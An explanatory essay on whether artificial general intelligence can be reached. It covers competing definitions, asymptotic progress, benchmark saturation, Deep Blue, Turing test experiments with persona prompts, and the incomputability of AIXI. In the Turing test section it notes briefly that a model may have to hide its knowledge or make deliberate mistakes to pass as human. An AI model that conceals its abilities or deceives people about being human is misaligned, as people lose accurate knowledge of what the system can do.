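# Whether artificial general intelligence can be reached or only approached

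## What it means to say AGI is approached but never reached

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether it already exists. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that AI had met some older definitions several years earlier but still lacked faculties that other definitions treat as essential. Some commentators hold that AI will keep getting closer to AGI but never reach it.

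Two forecasters can agree on what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about the date of AGI, because they use different thresholds for what counts as reaching it. One of them may say "never" while expecting machines to do nearly all the work that people now do. A reader who takes that "never" as a prediction of stagnation will prepare for the wrong future. Differing definitions are also a problem for lawmakers, since some official AI strategies refer to AGI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Pei Wang said it is impossible to write one regulation that fits all the definitions.

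### The asymptote

An asymptote is a value that a curve gets ever closer to without reaching it at any finite time. Suppose that an AI system's capability, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows this curve, with t in years:

C(t) = 100(1 − 2^−t)

The curve stands at 0 at the start, at 50 after one year, at 75 after two and at 87.5 after three. Each year it covers half of the distance that remains. It passes a threshold θ at the time t = log₂(100/(100 − θ)), which gives these dates:

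| Threshold | Years until the curve passes it |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 3.3 |
| 99 | 6.6 |
| 99.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | never |

The curve reaches every threshold below 100 eventually but never reaches 100 itself, so whether AGI is reached depends on whether its threshold is set at the curve's limit or below it. Climbing from 90 to 99 takes as long as climbing from 0 to 90, and climbing from 99 to 99.9 takes as long again. Forecasters who agree on the curve but set the threshold at different points near 100 will therefore predict dates years apart.

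The remaining gap soon becomes too small to detect reliably. If the scale measures the share of tasks that the system can do, after ten years the system fails about one task in a thousand. It would get a perfect score on a test of 500 randomly drawn tasks about six times in ten.

A flattening curve of scores is also weak evidence of a flattening ability. No score can exceed 100 percent, so a system's scores have to rise more slowly near the top even if its abilities keep growing. The theory of machine intelligence does, however, contain at least one real asymptote. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes "universal AI", a mathematically ideal agent that no computer can run and that real systems can only approximate. The paper defines AGI at a much lower level, roughly that of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

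### Where the term came from, and what people mean by it

Early uses of "artificial general intelligence" did not involve the physicist's picture of a limit. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" (quoted in Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). His examples included running a mine and piloting an airplane (reprinted in Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

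The researchers who made the term popular arrived at it separately from Gubrud. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a title to replace "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give the year as 2001.) Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later.

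The name also had a polemical use. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and who wanted to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as a pejorative aimed at everybody else. Neither use implies the goal was out of reach. Goertzel and his fellow pioneers expected machines to keep improving past the human level, which he described to Musser as "an arbitrary point".

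Definitions have multiplied since then, and most belong to one of four families.

Some definitions concern economic work. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had similarly tied human-level AI to automating most of the tasks that people do for pay.

Others concern human cognitive abilities. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. They propose testing AI systems and people on the same tasks and reporting the share of people each system outperforms in each faculty. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

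A third family is based on how efficiently a system learns, measured by how little experience it needs to pick up a skill it wasn't trained for. The AI researcher François Chollet is its best-known advocate. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, applied a similar standard when he told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be able to read far less than people have and still learn and reason better than they do.

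The most demanding definitions of AGI require human-level performance at everything. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) requires a system to match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold*, a guide for managers from the consultancy Gartner, uses the phrase "all cognitive tasks".

### "Most tasks" and "any task"

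Whether AGI has been reached can depend on whether its definition says "most tasks" or "any task". Suppose a test has 1,000 cognitive tasks, a hundred for each of the ten faculties, and a system matches the median adult on 940 of them. If AGI means "most tasks", the system needed only 501 and passed that number long ago, but if it means "any task", the system needs all 1,000 and has 60 to go.

Under a definition by faculties, the answer depends on where the 60 failures lie. If they are spread evenly, there are six per faculty, and they probably don't matter much. If all 60 are learning tasks, the system fails most of the test's learning tasks, and Burnell and colleagues would count that as a significant weakness however well it did elsewhere. OpenAI's definition weighs work by economic value, so the 60 tasks might hardly matter, or a large share of paid work might depend on them.

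In the blog post *Why AGI is impossible*, profbachman reverses a position taken a week earlier. The earlier post called AGI possible and defined it as the ability to do anything a person might do at a computer terminal. The later post argues that AI will handle a growing portion of human tasks but never all of them, so AGI in that sense is impossible. The author reconsidered the word "anything" in the definition, and need not have changed the forecast of what machines will do.

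*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) treats generality as success on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, with a tolerated failure rate δ. If a share η of that distribution is replaced with a task the system always fails, its success rate can be at most 1 − η, so it no longer counts as general once η exceeds δ. For example, if the definition tolerates 5 percent failures, a system that previously made no errors keeps its status when 4 percent of the test is replaced in this way but loses it at 6 percent. Requiring success on "any task" means δ must be close to zero, so even a tiny change can remove that status. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" shifts can overturn a claim of AGI in general, but the proof requires η to be larger than δ, so it supports this only for definitions that tolerate almost no failure.

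Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by replacing the single threshold with a series of levels. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind analyzed nine definitions and proposed their own scheme, which runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". They did not specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must master to count as general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel later objected that the scheme grades performance finely but still treats generality as yes or no. They propose five levels of generality as well. Levels are more informative than a single threshold, but each level is also a threshold, and somebody has to decide whether reaching it requires most of the tasks or all of them.

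### Benchmarks, saturation and harnesses

Researchers usually test whether a system has met a threshold with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A good benchmark allows fair comparison between systems, but it covers only the tasks included in it, and a published one may end up in models' training data. Burnell and colleagues therefore want tests that developers have not seen. They also find large gaps in existing benchmarks' coverage, particularly of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more critical, arguing that leaked data and the practice of tuning systems to popular tests make benchmark scores a poor guide to performance in real use.

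A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. On a test of 200 questions, scores of 98 and 98.5 percent differ by one answer. Scores on a saturated benchmark form a flat line at the top of the chart because the test has a maximum score, though a careless reader can take the line for a limit on AI. Researchers who want to see further progress have to write harder questions, and a critic may then complain that they have changed the goal.

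A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. With one harness a model may answer from memory, while with another it can search the internet, run programs and keep notes. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, because that is what people use and its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They concede that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. For example, a question about historical events tests a system's memory if it has no internet access, but its ability to search if it does. They conclude that the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools. A claim that a model has met or missed a threshold is therefore incomplete unless the testers describe the harness.

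### Four versions of the claim

In the levelling-off version, the threshold stays fixed and AI capability flattens out below it. Profbachman's post comes closest to describing a true asymptote, in which the share of tasks AI can do keeps rising but never reaches all of them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and calls AGI "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system required. Defenders of this argument do not accept rising benchmark scores as a sign that general intelligence is getting closer.

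Rapid growth in computing power is compatible with a plateau in AI capability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", the computing power available to AI after allowing for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then round the result, 11.25, down to ten. If every tenfold increase brought the same gain in capability, progress would follow a straight line and cross any fixed threshold. If each brought half the gain of the one before, progress would level off along the curve C(t) above. Genewein and colleagues do not think anybody can yet say which pattern will hold.

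Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at or near the human level unlikely. Machines can run faster when given more computing power, hold far more in working memory, and copy themselves exactly, along with their experience. These advantages seem a good reason to doubt that progress would stop at the human level. They are a weaker answer to profbachman, because Genewein and colleagues have collectives of AI systems in mind, and a million copies of one model may share a blind spot. Recent results in mathematics and programming do not look like a plateau. The same paper mentions AI runs that proved a result on the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and that moved a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

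A single system that clearly meets a threshold written down in advance and left unchanged would refute the levelling-off version for that threshold. The version could still be true for higher thresholds.

One meaning of the claim is that people keep moving the threshold for AGI. Rzeszucinski, in *We Will Never Achieve AGI*, expects no technical obstacle. He thinks people will keep declining to call the achievement AGI because they want to feel special and because of the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. In a personal essay, *The AGI Paradox*, zhimin-z similarly complains that people who say "AGI" have come to expect superhuman performance and demand a breadth from machines that no individual person has.

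In the moving-threshold version, AGI can stay out of reach even if capability never approaches a limit. If capability rises by 10 points a year forever, and critics raise the threshold at the same rate so that it is always 5 points above the best system, the gap stays at 5 points. A forecaster who accepts this version should therefore expect AI to become as powerful as the optimists say, and expect people to keep arguing about whether to call it AGI.

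The threshold has not always moved upward. Mitchell notes that as machines kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and covered only cognitive ones, and then only those a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Such definitions no longer cover Gubrud's mines and airplanes. Musser likewise writes that the field used to redraw the boundary after each advance to keep machines and people apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to collapse the distinction.

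The human side of the comparison can also move, even if the definition stays the same. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their tools and education improve, which makes human performance "a moving target". They propose using the median person today as the fixed point of comparison. The moving-threshold version of the claim would be much weaker if people who had set a threshold in advance, especially sceptics, agreed that a system had met it and left it unchanged.

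In the **undecidable-threshold** sense, no test or procedure can settle whether a system has met the threshold. Majumdar concludes that AGI is not something anyone can reach, verify and declare independently of a chosen distribution of tasks. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties that some computer programs have and others lack. If such a property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property. Majumdar defines AGI as a property of this kind and infers that there can be no universal certifier of AGI.

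Even if the proof is sound, it rules out less than the conclusion suggests. It rules out a procedure that works for every conceivable program, but a forecaster only needs to know about one system, on one agreed distribution of tasks, with reasonable confidence. Random sampling can provide that. If a system failed at least one task in a hundred, its chance of passing 300 randomly drawn tasks would be below 5 percent. Rice's theorem also may not apply, because it concerns programs that may run forever, while Majumdar gives each agent a finite budget. One could in principle run such an agent through a finite list of tasks and count its successes.

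Majumdar also argues, more convincingly, that a date for AGI has no definite meaning until the forecaster states the tasks, the scoring and the resources allowed. This is a reason to specify the threshold, but it does not rule out a system meeting it. No observation can refute a theorem, but if both sides accepted a test's tasks, scoring and budget beforehand, and independent testers then reproduced the result, that would show that the theorem does not prevent a practical verdict.

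The remaining possibility is that AGI is a **guiding ideal**, which gives research a direction but was never a state to be attained. Gartner lists this view as a "vision", one of five perspectives on AGI, and attributes it to "some artificial general intelligence enthusiasts" without naming any. The firm expects that if the view is catching on, AGI will appear in the mission statements of diverse companies. Such mentions would be weak evidence, since a company that intends to build AGI would also put it in its mission statement.

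Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue against using AGI as a "north-star goal", whether or not anyone expects to reach it. They think the shared term gives a false impression that researchers agree on what they are aiming for, and that the field would do better with many specific goals. If they are right, AGI fails even to give research a direction. But the researchers they criticize mostly want to achieve human-level AI, so the paper is better evidence that the goal is influential than that anyone believes it is unattainable.

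The guiding-ideal version is hard to sustain when people attach consequences to AGI's arrival. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Estimating those odds would make no sense if AGI were an ideal that could never be reached. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since spoken more loosely. In a 2024 interview he said that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity without defining AGI. This looser language is consistent with treating AGI as a guiding ideal, but equally consistent with wanting to keep the company's options open. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it said that AGI might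 have arrived or become imminent.

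## The Turing test and chess: thresholds that were passed and then set aside

Chess and conversation were tests of machine intelligence for decades before anyone used the term AGI. Machines have now passed both, and each time many people decided that the test meant less than they had thought.

### What people expected of a chess champion

Many people used to regard chess as the summit of human intellect and skill at the game as a sign of general intelligence, as Ensmenger recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote with William Chase in 1973 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert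 Simon*.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a more specific prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He wrote that no program built only for chess could beat everyone, in a passage Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought any program that could would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. Davis remembers finding this far-fetched even in 1979.

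The mathematician Claude Shannon had already described a method that needed no such traits in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). His program scores a position mainly by counting pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It then looks ahead, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. If its three possible moves lead at worst to scores of +1, −7 and −6, it plays the one that leads to +1. Shannon estimated that a game could continue from the opening position in about 10^120 ways, too many for any machine to search to the end, so the program stops after a few moves and relies on its scores.

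Shannon also predicted that success at chess would force people either to admit that machines can think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue searched about 200 million move sequences a second. In February 1996 it won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who recovered to win the match 4–2. Kasparov wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that a pawn sacrifice in that first game had given him his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence". He called the sacrifice "a wonderful and extremely human move".

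An upgraded Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in their May 1997 rematch. His title was not at stake, but Chabris points out in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov had never lost a match before. According to Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018), no computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls.

People had begun to reinterpret chess before Deep Blue won a match. After its only win in 1996, in the opening game, The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." A commentary in the Washington Examiner started from the premise that computers playing chess do not reason or think but "simply calculate". In 1998 Selmer Bringsjord, who taught logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, published "Chess Is Too Easy". According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Blues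 for Deep Blue*, he argued that computers may one day beat grandmasters regularly but will never be the intellectual equals of the people who made them.

### Turing's game and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a more precise one, based on a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

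The interrogator could ask about almost anything. Turing's examples were a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He conceded that a machine might fail the test because it thought in a very unhuman way, so he treated a failure as inconclusive. He saw no need to worry about this possibility if a machine could be built that played the game well, and he treated a pass as strong evidence.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) notes, this figure is part of the prediction and not of the test, although it is sometimes taken for the pass mark. As a pass mark it would be fairly low, since the machine would have to fool the interrogator only three times in ten.

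### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each judge exchange text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the judge had to choose which was human. This is harder for the machine than the two-party version, in which the judge talks to one partner and has no one to compare it with. In earlier three-party tests, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time.

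Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies participants for research. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

They tested three language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. For comparison, they added ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. In a longer "persona" prompt, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows the percentage of games in which judges chose the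 AI system as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Judges who guessed at random would pick the AI system as the human half of the time. Judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt significantly more often than that, so they were more likely to pick it than the real person. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker. Its score among the undergraduates was not significantly below 50 percent, but that doesn't show that judges couldn't tell it from a person. ELIZA's low score does show that not all the judges were guessing.

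The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's share, from 36 to 73 percent. Without it, the undergraduates identified the person significantly more often than chance whichever model they faced. Turing's forecast, which implied a threshold of 30 percent, came true about a quarter of a century late. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa exceeded that threshold even without the persona, though only in the Prolific group and in the combined figures.

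Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations. They recruited 205 new Prolific participants, ran 396 games, and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59 percent of games, LLaMa in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent. The longer test did not include undergraduates, who had been the better judges, so it leaves open whether people with shared knowledge of a campus could use the extra time to identify the models.

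Segersven and Henttonen (2026) later ran an independent test in Finland, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They expected a model to struggle in Finnish, which is scarcer than English in training data. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own persona prompt, which reduces the experimenters' influence on the result. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. That is close to chance, but with so few games, judges who are right about two-thirds of the time could also get this result.

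Other formats have given more mixed results. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models, in which participants sometimes mistook models for people but could still partly recognize human traits. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) covers 72,191 tests on conversation and five other tasks, such as captioning images. It reports that the gap is closing, but not that it has closed. A machine has passed the standard short version of the test, but nobody has shown that machines pass every version.

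### The AI effect

In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described the AI effect as an "odd paradox" in which AI's successes stop being counted as part of the field, leaving its researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar remark in 2002, but emphasized that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand how it works.

McCorduck's observation is about a machine's success and Brooks's is about explaining how it works, and one can happen without the other. Kasparov saw intelligence in a pawn move that he judged from the board. Someone who thought first of the 200 million sequences a second might have seen only arithmetic in the same move. Turing anticipated this reaction in 1950, when he predicted that describing a machine's method would fail to impress critics because they would think the method "really rather base".

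People can have good reasons to stop relying on a test after a machine passes it, although the AI effect is often cited as proof that critics of AI argue in bad faith. A threshold such as beating the world chess champion usually stands in for something harder to measure, in this case general intelligence. If a machine passes without having the ability the test was supposed to indicate, the test was a poor sign of that ability, and dropping it is fair. It is unfair to drop a test only because a machine has passed it.

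One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the critic's objection would apply to every possible machine. "It can't do anything except play chess" is true of only some machines, whereas "It only calculates" is true of any computer, however capable, so no result could answer it. It also helps to know whether anyone raised the objection before a machine passed.

### Was it fair to set chess aside?

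In 1996, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Within days of the rematch, he addressed both objections in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997). He agreed that the machine was not intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not recognize or pick up a chess piece, or discuss the game it had just won.

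McDermott rejected the popular argument that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, as the operations of single neurons presumably are not. If a grandmaster's skill came from unconsciously comparing a position with 10,000 remembered ones, people would call it insight, but they would call the same comparisons mechanical in a computer because they could see each laborious step. McDermott compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that airplanes fly on the grounds that their wings don't flap.

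Many people argued, unfairly, that brute-force search was entirely unlike Kasparov's thinking. According to MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, many commentators were tempted to make this argument because people dislike the idea that their own brains are "protein machines".

There is nevertheless a good case that the change was fair. Deep Blue showed that great skill at chess doesn't require a broad mind. It had been easy to assume otherwise, because every human grandmaster can also talk and recognize objects. Hofstadter had stated in advance which traits a champion program would have, and he rightly gave up his belief about chess when a program without them won a game. Ensmenger writes that computers got much better at chess, "but increasingly no one much cared". He adds that the search techniques that won tournaments produced few theoretical insights and drew researchers away from more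 general methods.

None of this settles Shannon's question of whether a chess machine thinks. McDermott called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, while Hofstadter said that chess requires no thought. The disagreement hardly matters for AGI, since both agreed that a machine could win at chess without being intelligent in general.

### Was it fair to set the Turing test aside?

Jones and Bergen's data give several reasons to doubt that the test measures intelligence. Judges took GPT-4o for a person no more often than they took ELIZA for one, although GPT-4o is far more capable. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it better at reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some of their most accurate verdicts were that a witness was human because it didn't know something an AI system would have known.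 A model may therefore have to hide what it knows to pass. Turing foresaw this and suggested that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

The results also depend on what judges believe about machines. In the Finnish experiment, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human writer in 23 exchanges and were right in only two. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game tests whether a system can pass as a member of a particular community. Jones and Bergen similarly suggest that it measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human. That would explain how GPT-4.5 could outscore real people.

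Some of these objections were made before any machine was close to passing the Turing test. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued around 1980 that passing might show only surface mimicry. Someone who agreed with them then and still does has not changed their standard.

There is also evidence of unfairness. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (the paper's title in 2025), one commenter would not grant that AI had passed until it did so under other conditions. Some such demands are reasonable, and Jones and Bergen want tests that last hours or use expert judges. But someone who had accepted five-minute tests with lay judges for years, and asked for more only when a model passed, would be raising the standard. Critics also can't attribute the result to simple tricks alone. As Jones and Bergen point out, a model in the three-party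 game has to seem more human than the real people it competes against, and slang by itself would hardly be enough.

### What moved

Machines have passed both tests, with Deep Blue's chess win in May 1997 and the standard three-party Turing test in 2025. Neither ability levelled off just below the threshold. Critics left the rules of chess alone, but people changed what they concluded from a pass. This only partly supports the moving-threshold version of the claim that AGI will never be reached, because much of the change corrected mistaken conclusions.

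Turing proposed conversation as a test in 1950, the year Shannon's paper appeared, so it was also not a new requirement that critics added after computers won at chess. Forecasters still use versions of his test in questions about when AGI will arrive. McDermott complained in 1997 that Deep Blue could not talk about its game, but machines have since learned to do this. Such an objection no longer applies once a machine gains the missing ability. A critic who discounts anything done by computation will discount every future computer too, and only that kind of objection could keep AGI out of reach forever.

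## AIXI: a mathematical ideal of intelligence that no computer can reach

Deep Blue and GPT-4.5 passed tests that many people had once taken as signs of general intelligence. AIXI, a different kind of goal, is a mathematical description of the most intelligent possible agent, and there is a proof that no computer can run it. It should therefore be the strongest candidate in AI for a goal that can be approached but never reached.

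### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine, however unlike a person. (Legg is the researcher who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence".) They started from an informal definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

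Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(μ,π)

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person, and μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. On each turn, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. Σ sums over all such environments that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. The result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

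K(μ) measures the complexity of the environment μ as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The weight 2^−K(μ) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count the most.

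Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test lists the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complex polynomial also fits all four numbers and continues with 58. Under their weights, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

Three environments show how the score works. The first two come from Legg and Hutter. In the alternating game, an agent earns 2^−k in round k if its action differs from its previous one, so an agent that always alternates earns 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. In the slide game, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there in round k earns 2^−(k+4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent then slides down in the next round, and sliding in round k earns 2^−k. An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total,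 and one that keeps climbing and sliding earns 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. The third environment is a game of chess in which a win earns 1.

Suppose the shortest programs for these environments are 3, 4 and 10 bits long. (Real ones would be much longer.) The weights are then 1/8, 1/16 and 1/1024. Ignoring the rounds an agent needs to learn the rules, the scores are:

| Agent | Alternating game | Slide game | Chess | Υ |
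|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess machine that otherwise repeats one action | 0 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Learner that considers only the next reward | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.066 |
| Learner that plans two rounds ahead | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Agent that does all three perfectly | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.084 |

The chess machine comes last, even though it wins at the hardest game. Legg and Hutter likewise expected Deep Blue to score below a very basic learning program. They were less sure about people. Because much of the human brain is specialized for information from the human senses, they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

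### The agent with the highest score

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It first gives every computable environment a prior probability, higher for simpler ones, using the same weights as the score Υ. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted them well and lowers the rest. Before each action, it works through every possible future, weighs each by its probability, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, so no agent can have a higher Υ.

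One obstacle to running AIXI is that no program can calculate K for every environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, also prove by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI's choices. Suppose one could. An environment could then contain a copy of that program and use it to predict the agent's next action. This environment gives no reward as long as the agent acts as predicted, and gives the full reward in every round after the agent first does something else.

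This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some prior weight w, greater than zero. AIXI always acts as predicted, because the copy computes AIXI's choices, so it earns nothing. It gradually learns to expect nothing, until the expected value of carrying on falls below w. Doing something else is then the better choice, because its expected value is at least w. The program that was supposed to compute the best choice has therefore failed to do so.

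Some incomputable quantities are still "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep producing provisional answers that eventually get as close as one likes to the right one. For example, a program can test whether another program ever stops by running it, answering "no" at first and changing the answer to "yes" if it stops. The answer will eventually be right, but a "no" is never guaranteed to be final. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise it is useless as a guide to practical research.

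Whether AIXI meets this standard depends on the version. Leike and Hutter allow environments to end, that is, to stop producing observations. Hutter's original definition for an unlimited future counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, and another gives 0.01 and then no further reward in a world that continues forever, this version of AIXI chooses the second. Leike and Hutter prove that this version is not limit computable on some reference machines. On those machines, neither is any agent that comes within a certain small distance of the best value possible under this definition.

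They then replace the definition with a "recursive" one that counts all the rewards an agent receives, even if the world later ends. Under this definition, an agent that comes within any chosen ε of the best possible value is limit computable, on every reference machine and with an unlimited future. A near-optimal AIXI with a fixed, finite lifetime is also limit computable. Their summary that AIXI "cannot be approximated using finite computation" therefore does not apply to every version.

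The exact recursive version remains incomputable. One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and establishing that two numbers are equal is harder than finding the larger of two different ones. An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε can ignore ties. But even this near-optimal version doesn't show how to build a working agent, because nobody can tell when the program has run for long enough.

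Leike and Hutter show that near-optimal behavior is computable in the ordinary sense when the agent already knows its environment and that environment is computable and certain to continue. Much of AIXI's difficulty comes from having to be ready for every computable environment at once.

### How close a computer can get

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score but can never equal it. They use a variant of the measure in which later rewards count for less, so a program can store AIXI's first few moves in a table and score close to AIXI whatever it does afterwards. If each round counts half as much as the one before, a table of ten moves gets within 1/1024 of the maximum.

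With four possible combinations of observation and reward in each round, that table needs 349,525 entries, and each additional round roughly quadruples it. The table exists mathematically, so for any threshold below AIXI's score, some program passes it. But the proof provides no general method for filling in the table, and it leaves open whether anybody will find that program.

The peak also depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most a constant number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, but each added bit halves the environment's weight. On a machine with chess built in, chess might take 3 bits, the alternating game 10, and the slide game 11. The chess machine from the table would then score 0.125, and the learner that plans ahead would score less than 0.001.

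Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter show that the effect can be severe without that restriction. They construct a machine that gives a large weight to an environment in which any departure from a chosen policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects more than some small minimum reward from doing so. Following the policy never produces evidence against this environment, so AIXI never learns that the penalty isn't real.

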